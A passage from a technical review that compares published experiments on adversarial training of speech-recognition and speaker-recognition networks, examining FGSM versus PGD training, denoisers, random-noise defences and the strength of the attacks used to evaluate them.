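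There is little good evidence that the accuracy gains from plain FGSM survive modern augmentation and pretraining. The only direct comparison found almost no gain on LibriSpeech, and the successors that did better changed how the perturbation is made or combined it with other augmentation. A benefit still seems possible where transcribed speech is scarce and differs from the recordings to be recognised. Testing this would require fine-tuning a pretrained recogniser with recorded noise and SpecAugment, then adding feature perturbations with gradient signs in one run and random signs in another, each at its own best ε. None of these experiments did so, and none used a model trained on anything like Whisper's 680,000 hours. The gains shrank on the larger Mandarin collection, which suggests that FGSM would add little at that scale.

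## Experiments that attack speech recognisers after adversarial training

Kürzinger and colleagues also tested their TED-talk recognisers on attacked speech, where the improvement was much larger than on ordinary recordings. They perturbed the test set's features with moving-window FGSM at ε = 0.3. The table gives WERs for three ways of producing the transcript.

| Recogniser | Attention only | Attention and CTC | Both, with a language model |
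|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 89.1% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| Trained on attention perturbations | 63.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Trained on mixed perturbations | 65.0% | 58.6% | 59.9% |

WER fell by 24 to 34 points, but the transcripts were still of little use. The lowest WER was 56.8%, compared with 16.9% for the same recogniser on the unperturbed talks.

### The same attack in training and testing

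These figures are hard to interpret because Kürzinger and colleagues don't say which network supplied the gradients for the test perturbations. They describe the attacked speech as one test set that every recogniser transcribed, so they probably computed the perturbations only once. If they used the baseline's gradients, the baseline faced a white-box attack while the adversarially trained recognisers faced only a transfer attack. Some of the improvement would then come from the difference between the networks.

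An attack can be much weaker when its perturbations are computed on a different recogniser from the one being attacked. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended recogniser, DeepSpeech 2, with FGSM perturbations of the waveform at ε = 0.001. Perturbations computed on DeepSpeech 2 itself raised its WER from 10.9% to 34.6%, but those computed on another recogniser raised it only to 15.1%. If Kürzinger and colleagues computed their perturbations on one of their trained recognisers, their result is stronger, because that network was tested on perturbations designed for it.

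Even then, the test would show little about other attacks. The training and test perturbations both came from a single gradient-sign step on the features, and the test used the largest ε from training. If training had caused gradient masking, a one-step test would give the same good result.

Żelasko and colleagues tested a defence that greatly reduced errors under a one-step attack but barely helped against a stronger one. They trained a Transformer recogniser on recordings with added random noise and no adversarial examples. Under FGSM at ε = 0.01, its WER was 25.4%, compared with 65.3% for the ordinary version, a larger fall than in the TED experiment. Under a stronger attack, which searches over many steps for a perturbation that produces a chosen phrase, its WER on the true words was 99.7%, compared with 102.6% for the ordinary version. The stronger attack could also use larger perturbations,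 so the number of steps isn't the only difference between the two attacks.

### Three error rates

Joshi and colleagues report two word error rates (WER) for attacked speech. Ground-truth WER compares the transcript with what the speaker said, and target WER compares it with the attacker's phrase. A good defence keeps ground-truth WER low and target WER high. They also report benign WER, the error rate on unattacked recordings, which shows whether a defence harms ordinary use.

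In the money-transfer example, the attacked recogniser returns "Transfer is sand from my account". The speaker said "This is the human ASR output", and only "is" matches, so the ground-truth WER is 83.3%. The transcript differs from the attacker's target, "Transfer $1000 from my account", by one substitution and one insertion, so the target WER is 40%.

A high target WER alone doesn't show that a defence works, because gibberish output under attack scores about 100% WER against both the attacker's target and the speaker's actual sentence. *Hear No Evil* (2022), a study of training recognisers on several tasks at once, relies mainly on target WER. This suits its focus on targeted attacks but doesn't measure how much of the speaker's sentence is still transcribed correctly.

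### Fine-tuning on seven-step attacks

Joshi and colleagues attacked a much more accurate recogniser than the one in the TED experiment. It was a hybrid system with a Conformer network, trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They reported that full adversarial training has trouble converging in speech recognition, so they fine-tuned the recogniser on waveform perturbations made with PGD-7 rather than FGSM.

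They drew ε for each perturbation uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.02. About half the training perturbations were therefore smaller than 0.0014, and only about 13% were larger than 0.01.

The test attacks were white-box and adaptive, and used FGSM and PGD to lower the loss on a wrong phrase of similar length. The training attack instead used PGD to raise the loss on the correct transcript. An untargeted test attack of the same size might have caused more transcription errors, so the ground-truth WERs below may understate the models' vulnerability.

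Every defended system also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the recording before transcribing it, a defence called randomised smoothing. The table includes a system with only this defence.

| System | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD-7, 0.001 | PGD-7, 0.01 | PGD-7, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.53% | 11.56% | 25.89% | 63.63% | 95.71% |
| Noise only | 4.66% | 13.12% | 10.48% | 65.68% | 94.73% |
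| Noise and fine-tuned recogniser | 4.73% | 20.48% | 5.90% | 40.42% | 93.71% |

At ε = 0.001, noise and fine-tuning together lowered WER by 20 points, but noise alone lowered it by 15. At ε = 0.01, the noise didn't help, so the drop in WER to 40.42% came from fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues didn't report results for a fine-tuned recogniser without noise, which would show whether fine-tuning works alone.

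Part of the noise's apparent benefit may come from a weakness in the test. Random noise changes the gradient each time the attacker computes it, which can make an attack with only seven steps less effective. To reduce this problem, Olivier and Raj (2021) averaged the gradient over 16 backward passes when they attacked their own noise-based defence in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. Joshi and colleagues do not describe any such averaging.

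None of the systems in the table withstood perturbations at ε = 0.1, but this level is very loud. For a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.063, an FGSM perturbation of that size has about two and a half times the power of the speech. Joshi and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise at this level would also badly damage recognition.

#### Why FGSM did more harm after fine-tuning

At ε = 0.01, fine-tuning raised the recogniser's WER against FGSM from 11.56% to 20.48%. Noise explains only a small part of the rise. One possible reason is that fine-tuning made the loss less curved, so FGSM's single step found more of the most harmful perturbations. In the undefended recogniser, PGD-7 did far more damage than FGSM at the same size, which suggests that a single full step often missed them. The gap between the two attacks shrank from 52 points to 20 after fine-tuning, which is consistent with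 this explanation, but Joshi and colleagues didn't measure curvature.

For security, the fall under PGD-7 matters more than the rise under FGSM, because an attacker with full access would choose the stronger attack. PGD-7 still produced twice as many errors as FGSM on the fine-tuned recogniser.

#### A sample of 100 recordings

Joshi and colleagues used the first 100 recordings of the LibriSpeech test set, as Żelasko and colleagues had done, because attacking the full set would take too much computation. The reported error rates imply a total of about 2,050 words, so one percentage point is about 20 errors. The undefended recogniser had a WER of 4.53% on the sample, close to its 4.34% on the full test set.

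The random noise also makes the results vary between runs. Without an attack, one system with noise has a WER of 4.95% in one set of results and 4.63% in another. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point improvement under PGD-7 at ε = 0.01.

### Denoisers and five hundred steps

Joshi and colleagues also tried a denoiser, a convolutional network that takes an attacked waveform and tries to return the original. They trained it on stored adversarial examples made with 10 to 200 PGD steps. Some examples limited the largest change to any sample, and others limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Storing the examples in advance avoided computing such long attacks during training, which they said could take months.

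They used the denoiser in three ways. The simplest was to put it in front of the recogniser without further training. In the two joint variants, they computed PGD-7 perturbations through the denoiser and recogniser together and fine-tuned on them, updating either both networks or only the denoiser.

The next table compares the systems at ε = 0.01. It includes PGD-500, which runs for 500 steps and gives the attacker a much better chance of producing the chosen phrase. Every system except the undefended one adds random noise.

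| System | No attack | PGD-7, ground truth | PGD-500, ground truth | PGD-500, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.53% | 63.63% | 97.81% | 40.71% |
| Noise only | 4.66% | 65.68% | 101.41% | 16.37% |
| Denoiser, no joint training | 4.95% | 40.61% | 94.05% | 55.40% |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 4.73% | 40.42% | 68.84% | 91.07% |
| Both networks fine-tuned | 5.22% | 12.19% | 62.36% | 97.94% |
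| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.64% | 10.29% | 25.40% | 100.05% |

Seven steps were too few to rank these defences. Under PGD-7, the ordinary denoiser looked as good as the fine-tuned recogniser, but under PGD-500 it was 25 points worse. The two joint variants were also close under PGD-7, but under PGD-500 the one with both networks fine-tuned had more than twice the other's WER. An attack with more than 500 steps might change the figures again.

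Fine-tuning the recogniser did much more to block the attacker's phrase than to preserve the speaker's words. Under PGD-500 at ε = 0.01, its target WER was 91.07%, so the attacker rarely got much of the phrase, but its ground-truth WER was still 68.84%. At ε = 0.1, where the attack was very loud, fine-tuning made it slightly more successful, with a target WER of 10.03% compared with 16.47% for the undefended recogniser.

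The frozen-recogniser variant was the best defence against PGD, but without an attack it made about 25% more errors than the undefended recogniser. Joshi and colleagues had expected freezing to protect ordinary accuracy, but updating both networks gave a lower WER on unattacked speech. Against FGSM at ε = 0.1, the frozen variant had a WER of 90.05%, worse than the undefended recogniser's 74.84%, while the variant with both networks fine-tuned had 21.40%.

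The denoisers also had an advantage in this comparison, because they had been trained on attacks with up to 200 steps and two kinds of size limit, whereas the fine-tuned recogniser had been trained only on PGD-7. Part of their gain may therefore come from the wider range of training attacks rather than from the denoiser's design.

Joshi and colleagues' results show that the frozen variant reduces ground-truth WER under PGD-7 by a mean of 22.3 points. (Their abstract calls this change an increase.) The mean covers five perturbation sizes, with improvements ranging from 0.2 points at ε = 0.0001 to 53.3 points at ε = 0.01.

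### Training with FGSM and attacking with PGD

Neither the TED experiment nor Joshi and colleagues' tests show how a recogniser trained with FGSM performs against PGD. Żelasko and colleagues used no adversarial training because they were concerned that it can fail against attacks absent from training. They chose defences that process the audio before it reaches the recogniser. Two other studies did test an FGSM-trained recogniser against PGD, but each has a serious limitation.

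#### A white-box test at one small epsilon

In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained CTC recognisers on LibriSpeech with several methods and attacked each with full access to its weights. Their own method, MixPGD, adds a second term to the loss that the attack is designed to increase. This term measures how much the network's predictions differ from those for the original recording, so it doesn't need the correct transcript.

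| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training | MixPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.78% | 33.70% | 33.16% | 29.02% |
| FGSM | 48.70% | 40.23% | 39.20% | 35.07% |
| PGD-20 | 69.69% | 40.29% | 39.59% | 35.29% |
| PGD-100 | 75.61% | 40.45% | 41.02% | 35.39% |

FGSM training worked about as well as PGD training here. Increasing the attack from one step to 100 raised the WER of the FGSM-trained recogniser by only 0.2 points, compared with 27 points for the undefended one. There is no sign of catastrophic overfitting. Perturbations computed on a different recogniser also did less damage than those computed from the network's own gradients, as expected if the gradients were not misleading.

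FGSM training raised WER on unperturbed speech by 4.9 points, although the character error rate fell slightly, from 11.3% to 10.9%. The recogniser apparently made fewer character errors but spread them over more words. Its WER was already 28.78% before any attack, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to accurate recognisers.

The larger limitation is that Huq and colleagues used only one perturbation size, ε = 0.00004. They don't make clear whether it applies to waveform samples or mel features. On a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, it would be just over one level of 16-bit audio. In Żelasko and colleagues' tests, a PGD-7 waveform attack two and a half times as large raised the WER of undefended DeepSpeech 2 only from 10.9% to 15.2%. The much greater damage in Huq and colleagues' experiment suggests that they perturbed features, though they also used a different recogniser and more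 attack steps.

Either way, the result doesn't tell us whether FGSM training would hold up at a larger ε, where it can collapse in image recognition.

#### A larger epsilon with precomputed perturbations

Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, used much larger perturbations to design an audio CAPTCHA, a test that a website plays to visitors to keep out automated programs. The adversarial examples protect the website, and an intruder might train a recogniser to withstand them.

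The test recordings were made with 50 PGD steps on Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Each sample could change by up to 350 on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.011 on the ±1 scale, and the mean SNR was 15.9 dB. The attack raised DeepSpeech's WER from 6.63% to 111.88%. Training on FGSM examples lowered the WER on the same attacked recordings to 87.11%, and training on PGD examples lowered it to 39.28%. The FGSM-trained version transcribed only 0.2% of the recordings perfectly, and the PGD-trained version 13.2%.

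PGD training has a large advantage, but Hossen and Hei computed all the training perturbations once, on the original DeepSpeech, whereas adversarial training usually recomputes them as the network changes. The test perturbations also came from the original DeepSpeech, so PGD training had prepared the network for almost exactly the attack it would face.

New perturbations computed after the training removed that advantage. The WER was then 86.77% for the FGSM-trained version and 100.53% for the PGD-trained version, and neither transcribed a single recording perfectly. Hossen and Hei don't make clear whether they computed a separate set of perturbations for each version. If they used one set for both, at least one of these figures is for a transfer attack.

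Neither study tests the combination that would be most informative, which is to train an accurate recogniser with FGSM perturbations recomputed throughout training, at several values of ε up to about 0.01, and then attack it using hundreds of PGD steps and full access to its weights. Such an experiment would also need a random-sign control.

### The cost of stronger training

Olivier and Raj argue that the computation required for PGD training, already heavy for classifiers, is an even greater obstacle in speech recognition, where strong attacks take much longer to compute. They describe Sun and colleagues' 2018 FGSM method as simpler but "not nearly as robust as PGD training", though they don't compare the two methods on speech themselves. Huq and colleagues later found the methods nearly equal at the small ε they used, which doesn't support that claim.

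*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports that training a Kaldi recogniser with PGD on Mini LibriSpeech, which has only five hours of audio, took about ten days on six graphics cards. At the same rate per hour of audio, training on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech would take more than five years on the same cards. This is a rough estimate, since a larger collection may need fewer passes and newer hardware is faster.

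Adversarial training also made the Kaldi recogniser less accurate on unattacked speech. With ε = 0.002, its WER rose from 10.69% to 19.82%, and near ε = 0.006 the training no longer converged. The researchers suggested that large perturbations overwhelm the many audio samples that are close to zero. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced accuracy on unattacked speech far less, perhaps because they started from a recogniser trained on 960 hours of speech and used mostly small perturbations.

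Olivier and Raj used random noise to avoid computing attacks during training. They fine-tuned a trained recogniser on noisy speech for one pass through the data. To transcribe a recording, they ran the recogniser on several copies, each with different random noise, and combined the transcripts by voting on each word. Attackers needed perturbations about ten times larger to make the recogniser output even part of a chosen phrase. The defence moves much of the computation from training to everyday use, because voting on 16 transcripts requires running the recogniser 16 times per recording.

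More computing power may not make recognisers fully robust to attack. Nafez and colleagues found in 2026 that even after standard adversarial fine-tuning, large recognisers had a word error rate (WER) under attack that was too high for practical use. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of the task, since a model such as Whisper has to choose each token in a long transcript from a vocabulary of more than 50,000.

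## Speaker recognition experiments that vary the attack and epsilon

Researchers in speaker recognition have tested more directly how FGSM training compares with PGD training as ε grows, which the transcription experiments leave unresolved. They trained the same speech network with each method, varied ε, and attacked each version in several ways.

A speaker recognition network identifies who is talking, regardless of the words. In the main experiments, it chooses from a fixed list of people whose voices it was trained on. Each recording therefore has a single label, whereas a transcription system has to get a whole sequence of words right. The experiments measure accuracy, the percentage of recordings for which the network picks the right person. Speaker recognition and transcription start from similar log-mel features. The speaker recognition attacks below all change the waveform, with ε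 on the ±1 scale.

### Small networks trained from scratch

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of LibriSpeech from 251 speakers, with 90% of each person's recordings for training and the rest for testing. Their network had eight convolutional layers and only 219,000 weights. They trained it for 30 epochs at ε = 0.002, with equal numbers of original and perturbed recordings in each mini-batch. They then attacked it at the same ε with full access to its weights. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

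| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Smoothness penalty | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
| PGD-100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, originally designed for image classifiers, searches for a small perturbation that makes a wrong answer score higher than the right one. The smoothness penalty discourages sharp changes in the network's output when the input changes slightly.

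FGSM training lowered accuracy on clean speech by 12 points and didn't help against FGSM. This differs from catastrophic overfitting in image networks, where accuracy under FGSM rises sharply while accuracy under PGD collapses. Jati and colleagues don't report the spread across the ten runs, so a few very bad runs may have pulled the average down.

After PGD-10 training, accuracy fell only slightly when attacks used more steps, from about 48% under PGD-10 to 45% under PGD-20 and 43% under PGD-100. The attacker's step size also matters. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, trained a different network on 251 speakers with PGD-10. With steps of ε/5, the size Jati and colleagues used, PGD-100 left it with 53.8% accuracy. With steps of ε/40, accuracy fell to 47.0% on a sample of 1,000 recordings. The 43%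 above is therefore probably somewhat too high.

Jati and colleagues also trained a network on recordings with added white noise scaled to the same ε, but this did not protect it as adversarial training did. Accuracy on clean speech rose by one point, while accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and accuracy under PGD-100 stayed at zero.

#### The same network with a different training recipe

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* with the same data, network design and ε. They trained for 200 epochs instead of 30 and replaced the Adam optimiser with stochastic gradient descent, lowering the learning rate in stages.

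| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 57.0% | 14.9% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 97.3% | 88.8% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Hybrid, 10 steps | 97.7% | 90.1% | 81.1% | 78.8% |

With the new training recipe, FGSM training lowered the score on clean speech by only two points and gave real protection against FGSM. The very poor result in the earlier experiment was therefore due in large part to its training recipe. The new recipe also improved PGD training, which still scored 66 points higher than FGSM training under PGD-40.

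The hybrid method also takes ten steps, but its perturbations raise three losses at once. One ignores the speaker's label and measures how far the network's outputs for a mini-batch have moved from their original values, so label leaking cannot occur through that loss. Used alone, the label-free loss gave only 53.2% under PGD-40, no better than ordinary PGD training.

### A pretrained network and a grid of epsilons

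*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, a 2021 paper by Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, has the widest comparison of ε values. Joshi also led the 2022 work on fine-tuning a transcription system against PGD-7.

The experiments started with a 34-layer network already trained on speech from 6,114 speakers with recorded noise and echo added. Its last two layers were adapted to 40 LibriSpeech speakers, and then all the layers were fine-tuned on adversarial examples. Some versions were trained with one fixed ε and others with a new random ε for each update. The test set has 1,283 recordings.

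The table gives accuracy in percent. The number after each attack is its ε. BIM is the basic iterative method, a form of PGD.

| Training | No attack | FGSM 0.01 | FGSM 0.1 | BIM 0.001 | BIM 0.01 | BIM 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100.0 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| FGSM, 0.0001 | 98.8 | 63.7 | 53.9 | 45.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| FGSM, 0.001 | 97.5 | 80.9 | 49.2 | 80.9 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
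| FGSM, 0.01 | 71.9 | 95.8 | 74.7 | 55.5 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 46.4 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 36.1 | 22.2 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| FGSM, random 0–0.01 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 63.6 | 77.0 | 24.5 | 7.2 | 32.3 |
| FGSM, random 0–0.1 | 72.8 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 50.9 | 22.0 | 20.9 | 23.1 |
| PGD, 0.0001 | 98.8 | 58.1 | 48.3 | 55.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 97.2 | 77.8 | 32.3 | 90.3 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 70.9 | 55.8 | 25.2 | 66.9 | 39.2 | 8.3 | 32.5 |
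| PGD, random 0–0.01 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 8.9 | 30.3 |

The table has no row for PGD training with epsilon above 0.01 because that training didn't converge. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues ran BIM with 7, 50 and 100 steps. They label the 50- and 100-step results separately in a test of another defence, so the BIM figures here probably come from seven steps. If so, BIM is a weaker test here than PGD-100.

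At ε = 0.001, FGSM training raised accuracy under BIM of the same size from 2.3% to 80.9% and lowered accuracy on clean speech by only 2.5 points. PGD training did better, with 90.3% under BIM, but the gap between the two methods was much smaller than in the experiments with small networks.

#### FGSM as a test

The undefended network had 92.3% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.01 and 0.0% under BIM at the same ε. A team that tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the network hardly needed a defence. Its accuracy under FGSM rose slightly as ε increased from 0.001 to 0.1, and Jati and colleagues saw a similar rise in their undefended network. A larger ε gives the attacker more freedom, so accuracy probably rose because a single large step often misses the harmful perturbations.

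Fine-tuning made the network much more vulnerable to loud FGSM perturbations. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 93.4% for the undefended network and 25.0% after PGD training with random ε. The 2022 transcription experiment had a similar result at ε = 0.01, possibly because fine-tuning straightened the loss and made the single step more effective, or because the network lost some of the noise tolerance it had gained in pretraining.

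The comparison also slightly favours the undefended network. Its figures are identical to those of a version whose last two layers had been fine-tuned on loud random noise. Without that fine-tuning, accuracy under FGSM at an epsilon of 0.1 was 85.6%.

#### Random noise as a comparison

Fine-tuning the whole network on random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 gave 17.2% accuracy under BIM at ε = 0.001, while FGSM training with far quieter perturbations gave 80.9%. The direction of the training perturbation mattered for resistance to attack, as it did for accuracy on Aurora-4.

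Noise appeared to be a much better defense when Joshi, Villalba and colleagues also added it to each recording at test time. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, accuracy was 97.7% under BIM at ε = 0.01, compared with 39.4% for the best PGD-trained network. This result may overstate the protection, because Chen and colleagues found that attackers with full access could overcome added noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise.

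One defence resynthesised the speech before recognition. Under BIM at ε = 0.01, its accuracy was 99.5% when the attacker approximated the gradient through the resynthesis step, but 0.8% when the attacker computed it exactly. Researchers are still working on removing perturbations before recognition, as in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026).

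### More accurate under attack than on clean speech

The network trained with FGSM at ε = 0.1 was 96.1% accurate under FGSM at the same ε but 46.4% accurate on clean speech. Under BIM at ε = 0.001, a perturbation one hundredth as large, its accuracy was 36.1%. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues describe this as overfitting to adversarial attacks. It could be catastrophic overfitting, label leaking or both.

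The results under BIM are evidence of catastrophic overfitting. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 96.1% under FGSM and 37.5% under BIM, and even 37.5% overstates the network's robustness. Accuracy under BIM was 22.2% at ε = 0.01 and 42.2% at ε = 0.2, although every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.2. An attacker with the larger limit could reuse the smaller perturbations, so the network's accuracy against a strong attack at 0.1 or 0.2 is at most 22.2%. BIM's steps of ε/5 were probably too large to find the most harmful perturbations.

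Other features of the result fit less well. The speaker network's accuracy on clean speech fell by more than half, whereas collapsed image networks usually stay accurate on unperturbed images. The collapse in image networks is also sudden, but there are no training curves to show whether the same happened in the speaker network.

Label leaking would explain why the network did better with the perturbation than without it. The test attack computed its gradient from the true speaker label, and at ε = 0.1 the perturbation is often louder than the speech, so it could carry a strong clue to that label. The 50-point gap is far larger than the gap for Kurakin and colleagues' image network, which had 76.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and up to 88.7% under FGSM.

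But high accuracy under FGSM isn't strong evidence of leaking here, because the undefended network already had 93.4% under the same attack. The 46.4% accuracy on clean speech is more unusual. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues describe fine-tuning on adversarial examples and don't mention mixing in the originals. If they used only adversarial examples, fine-tuning on loud perturbations may have made the network worse at recognizing speakers in clean recordings.

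Two tests would help separate these explanations. The first computes the FGSM perturbation from the network's predicted speaker instead of the true one, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend. The second adds noise of size 0.1 with random signs. If the network also did well on this noise, it would have learned to tolerate loud noise, whereas a sharp drop in accuracy would suggest that it was getting the label from the FGSM pattern.

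The existing evidence supports catastrophic overfitting better than label leaking, which is plausible but unproven. The two may share a cause. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found label leaking and gradient masking together in image networks after one-step training, and starting each perturbation from a random point helped prevent both. One-step training can reshape the loss until a full step lowers it, which is how *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* explains label leaking. Even then, shorter steps still find harmful perturbations.

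### Drawing epsilon at random

Varying ε between 0 and 0.01 during FGSM training raised accuracy on clean speech to 89.1%, from 71.9% with ε fixed at 0.01. Accuracy under BIM rose from 55.5% to 77.0% at ε = 0.001 but fell from 30.6% to 24.5% at ε = 0.01. With fixed ε, accuracy had been suspiciously higher under FGSM than on clean speech. This gap almost disappeared with varied ε, when accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.01 was 89.5%.

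With the same random range, FGSM training also beat PGD training in accuracy by 13.6 points on clean speech and 4.3 points under BIM at 0.001. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which neither network had trained on, FGSM training reached 32.3% and PGD training 30.3%. PGD training was more accurate under BIM at 0.01, with 39.4% against 24.5%. With 1,283 recordings, each figure has a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, so the Carlini-Wagner results are effectively tied. The other differences are probably too large to come from sampling error alone, but Joshi, Villalba and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and accuracy could vary between runs by more than the sampling error.

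FGSM's lead under the small BIM attack came from its higher starting accuracy. The attack lowered the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by 12.1 points and the PGD-trained network's by only 2.8. PGD training at a fixed ε of 0.001 did better than either, with 97.2% on clean speech and 90.3% under the attack. A defender worried about perturbations of that size would therefore still choose PGD with a matching ε. FGSM with random ε is more attractive to someone who wants some protection against larger perturbations but can't accept PGD's loss of accuracy on clean speech.

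It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from varying ε, because drawing it evenly from 0 to 0.01 also halves its average to 0.005, and the experiments include no network trained at a fixed 0.005. PGD training gained less from random ε, about five points on clean speech and six under BIM at 0.001. Smaller steps may help FGSM in particular by keeping its linear approximation more accurate, which would explain the difference.

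Image experiments give that idea some support. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that overly large steps cause catastrophic overfitting, especially on images with large gradients, and that adapting the step to each image avoids it. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues instead prevented catastrophic overfitting by adding stronger random noise before the FGSM step and not clipping the result.

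Choosing ε at random during FGSM training doesn't preserve accuracy on clean speech if the range is too wide. When ε ranged from 0 to 0.1, only a tenth of the values were below 0.01. Accuracy fell to 72.8% on clean speech but was 94.1% under FGSM at ε = 0.1, so the network was again more accurate under attack than without it.

### Attacks that minimise a different norm

FGSM and PGD training limit the largest change to any one sample. The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack is instead designed to keep the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation small. Jati and colleagues' PGD-trained network had only 9% accuracy against this attack, and they suggest this was because training had used only L-infinity perturbations.

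Another possible explanation for the low accuracy is that this attack has no fixed size limit, so it can keep enlarging the perturbation until the network errs. The size of the successful perturbations is therefore more informative about the defence than accuracy alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the network had 0% accuracy under the attack before and after PGD training, but the average SNR fell from 55.9 to 37.0 dB, which means the perturbations became almost nine times larger in amplitude. An automatic estimate of sound quality, on a scale that ends at 4.5, dropped from 4.47 to 3.91. L-infinity training did carry over to some extent, since the attack needed larger perturbations to succeed.

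Chen and colleagues also combined PGD training with a randomised compression of the speech features, which raised accuracy under the L2 attack to 96.0%. But when they set the attack to produce more confident errors, it succeeded almost every time, at an SNR of 15.6 dB.

Experiments on environmental sounds, such as sirens and barking dogs, provide similar evidence for FGSM training. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six image-style networks on FGSM-perturbed spectrograms and attacked them with six other methods. With no limit on perturbation size, the attacks still reached a success score above 0.9 out of 1, but on average they needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before the training. Accuracy on unperturbed sounds also fell, in some cases by more than 20 points.

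The tie between FGSM and PGD training in the 40-speaker experiment is harder to interpret. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for only ten optimisation steps at each setting of its trade-off between perturbation size and success. Accuracies near 30% may mean that the attack often ran out of steps. The team also doesn't report how large the successful perturbations were for each network, so one defence may have forced the attacker to add more noise than the other did.

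### Why the verdicts differ

After FGSM training, accuracy was 0% under PGD-100 in the first experiment and 80.9% under BIM in the 40-speaker experiment. Part of the difference is because the second figure was measured with an ε half as large, probably with seven attack steps instead of 100, and with 40 possible speakers instead of 251.

Pretraining is another likely reason. A network that already separates thousands of voices needs only a modest adjustment, and in image recognition fine-tuning was more stable under FGSM than training from scratch. Size may also help, since wider versions of Kurakin and colleagues' image network kept more of their accuracy under one-step attacks, and usually under multi-step ones too. The 34-layer speaker network is both deeper than the eight-layer one and the only one with pretraining, so the effects of size and pretraining can't be separated.

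The training recipe had a large effect on accuracy after PGD training. Nearly identical networks scored 43% under PGD-100 with one recipe and about 76% under PGD-40 with the other. The extra attack steps account for little of this gap, since Pal and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable from 10 to 100 steps. Accuracy after FGSM training rose only from 0% to 9.6%, so a better recipe alone probably wouldn't have brought it close to the result with the pretrained network. Finding the cause would require training a pretrained network and the same network with random starting weights, using FGSM at both fixed and random ε, and attacking each with PGD-100.

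### What may carry over to transcription

The accuracies themselves don't carry over to speech recognition. In speaker recognition, a perturbation either changes the chosen speaker or fails, while in transcription it can change one word and leave the rest correct. A speaker network also makes one decision from the whole recording, while a transcription system makes many decisions from short stretches of sound.

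Label leaking may be easier in speaker recognition than in speech recognition, because every sample of the perturbation can indicate the same speaker, while leaking a transcript requires encoding words in order. This is a conjecture, and it applies less to hybrid speech recognition systems like the one Sun and colleagues trained in 2018, where each short input has a single label.

The effect of ε seems more likely to carry over, because it appears in both tasks. FGSM and PGD training were nearly equal in Huq and colleagues' transcription test at a very small ε. In the pretrained speaker network, they were fairly close at 0.001, but FGSM training broke down at 0.1. These values can't serve as thresholds for systems that perturb features, since the units differ. But for a pretrained transcription system with waveform perturbations, FGSM fine-tuning with small, random ε is a reasonable method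 to try and takes little compute. The 2022 transcription experiment used a similar method with PGD-7, which takes more compute.

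## Attacks from other models and attacks of a different form

An attacker may not have the exact recogniser a company runs, and may use a different kind of perturbation from the one it was trained on. Two studies from 2026 test adversarially trained recognisers under these conditions, but neither reports results for plain FGSM training. Nafez and colleagues trained on waveform perturbations from ten PGD steps with momentum, so each step also follows the gradients from earlier steps. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* covers four kinds of adversarial training. It doesn't state which attack produced the training examples, although it cites Mądry and colleagues' work on PGD.

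The results therefore apply to FGSM training only by analogy. If an attack succeeds against a PGD-trained recogniser because it falls outside the box of allowed perturbations, it will probably succeed against an FGSM-trained one too, since both kinds of training use perturbations from the same box. But an attack that PGD training stops might still succeed against an FGSM-trained recogniser.

### What the warnings rest on

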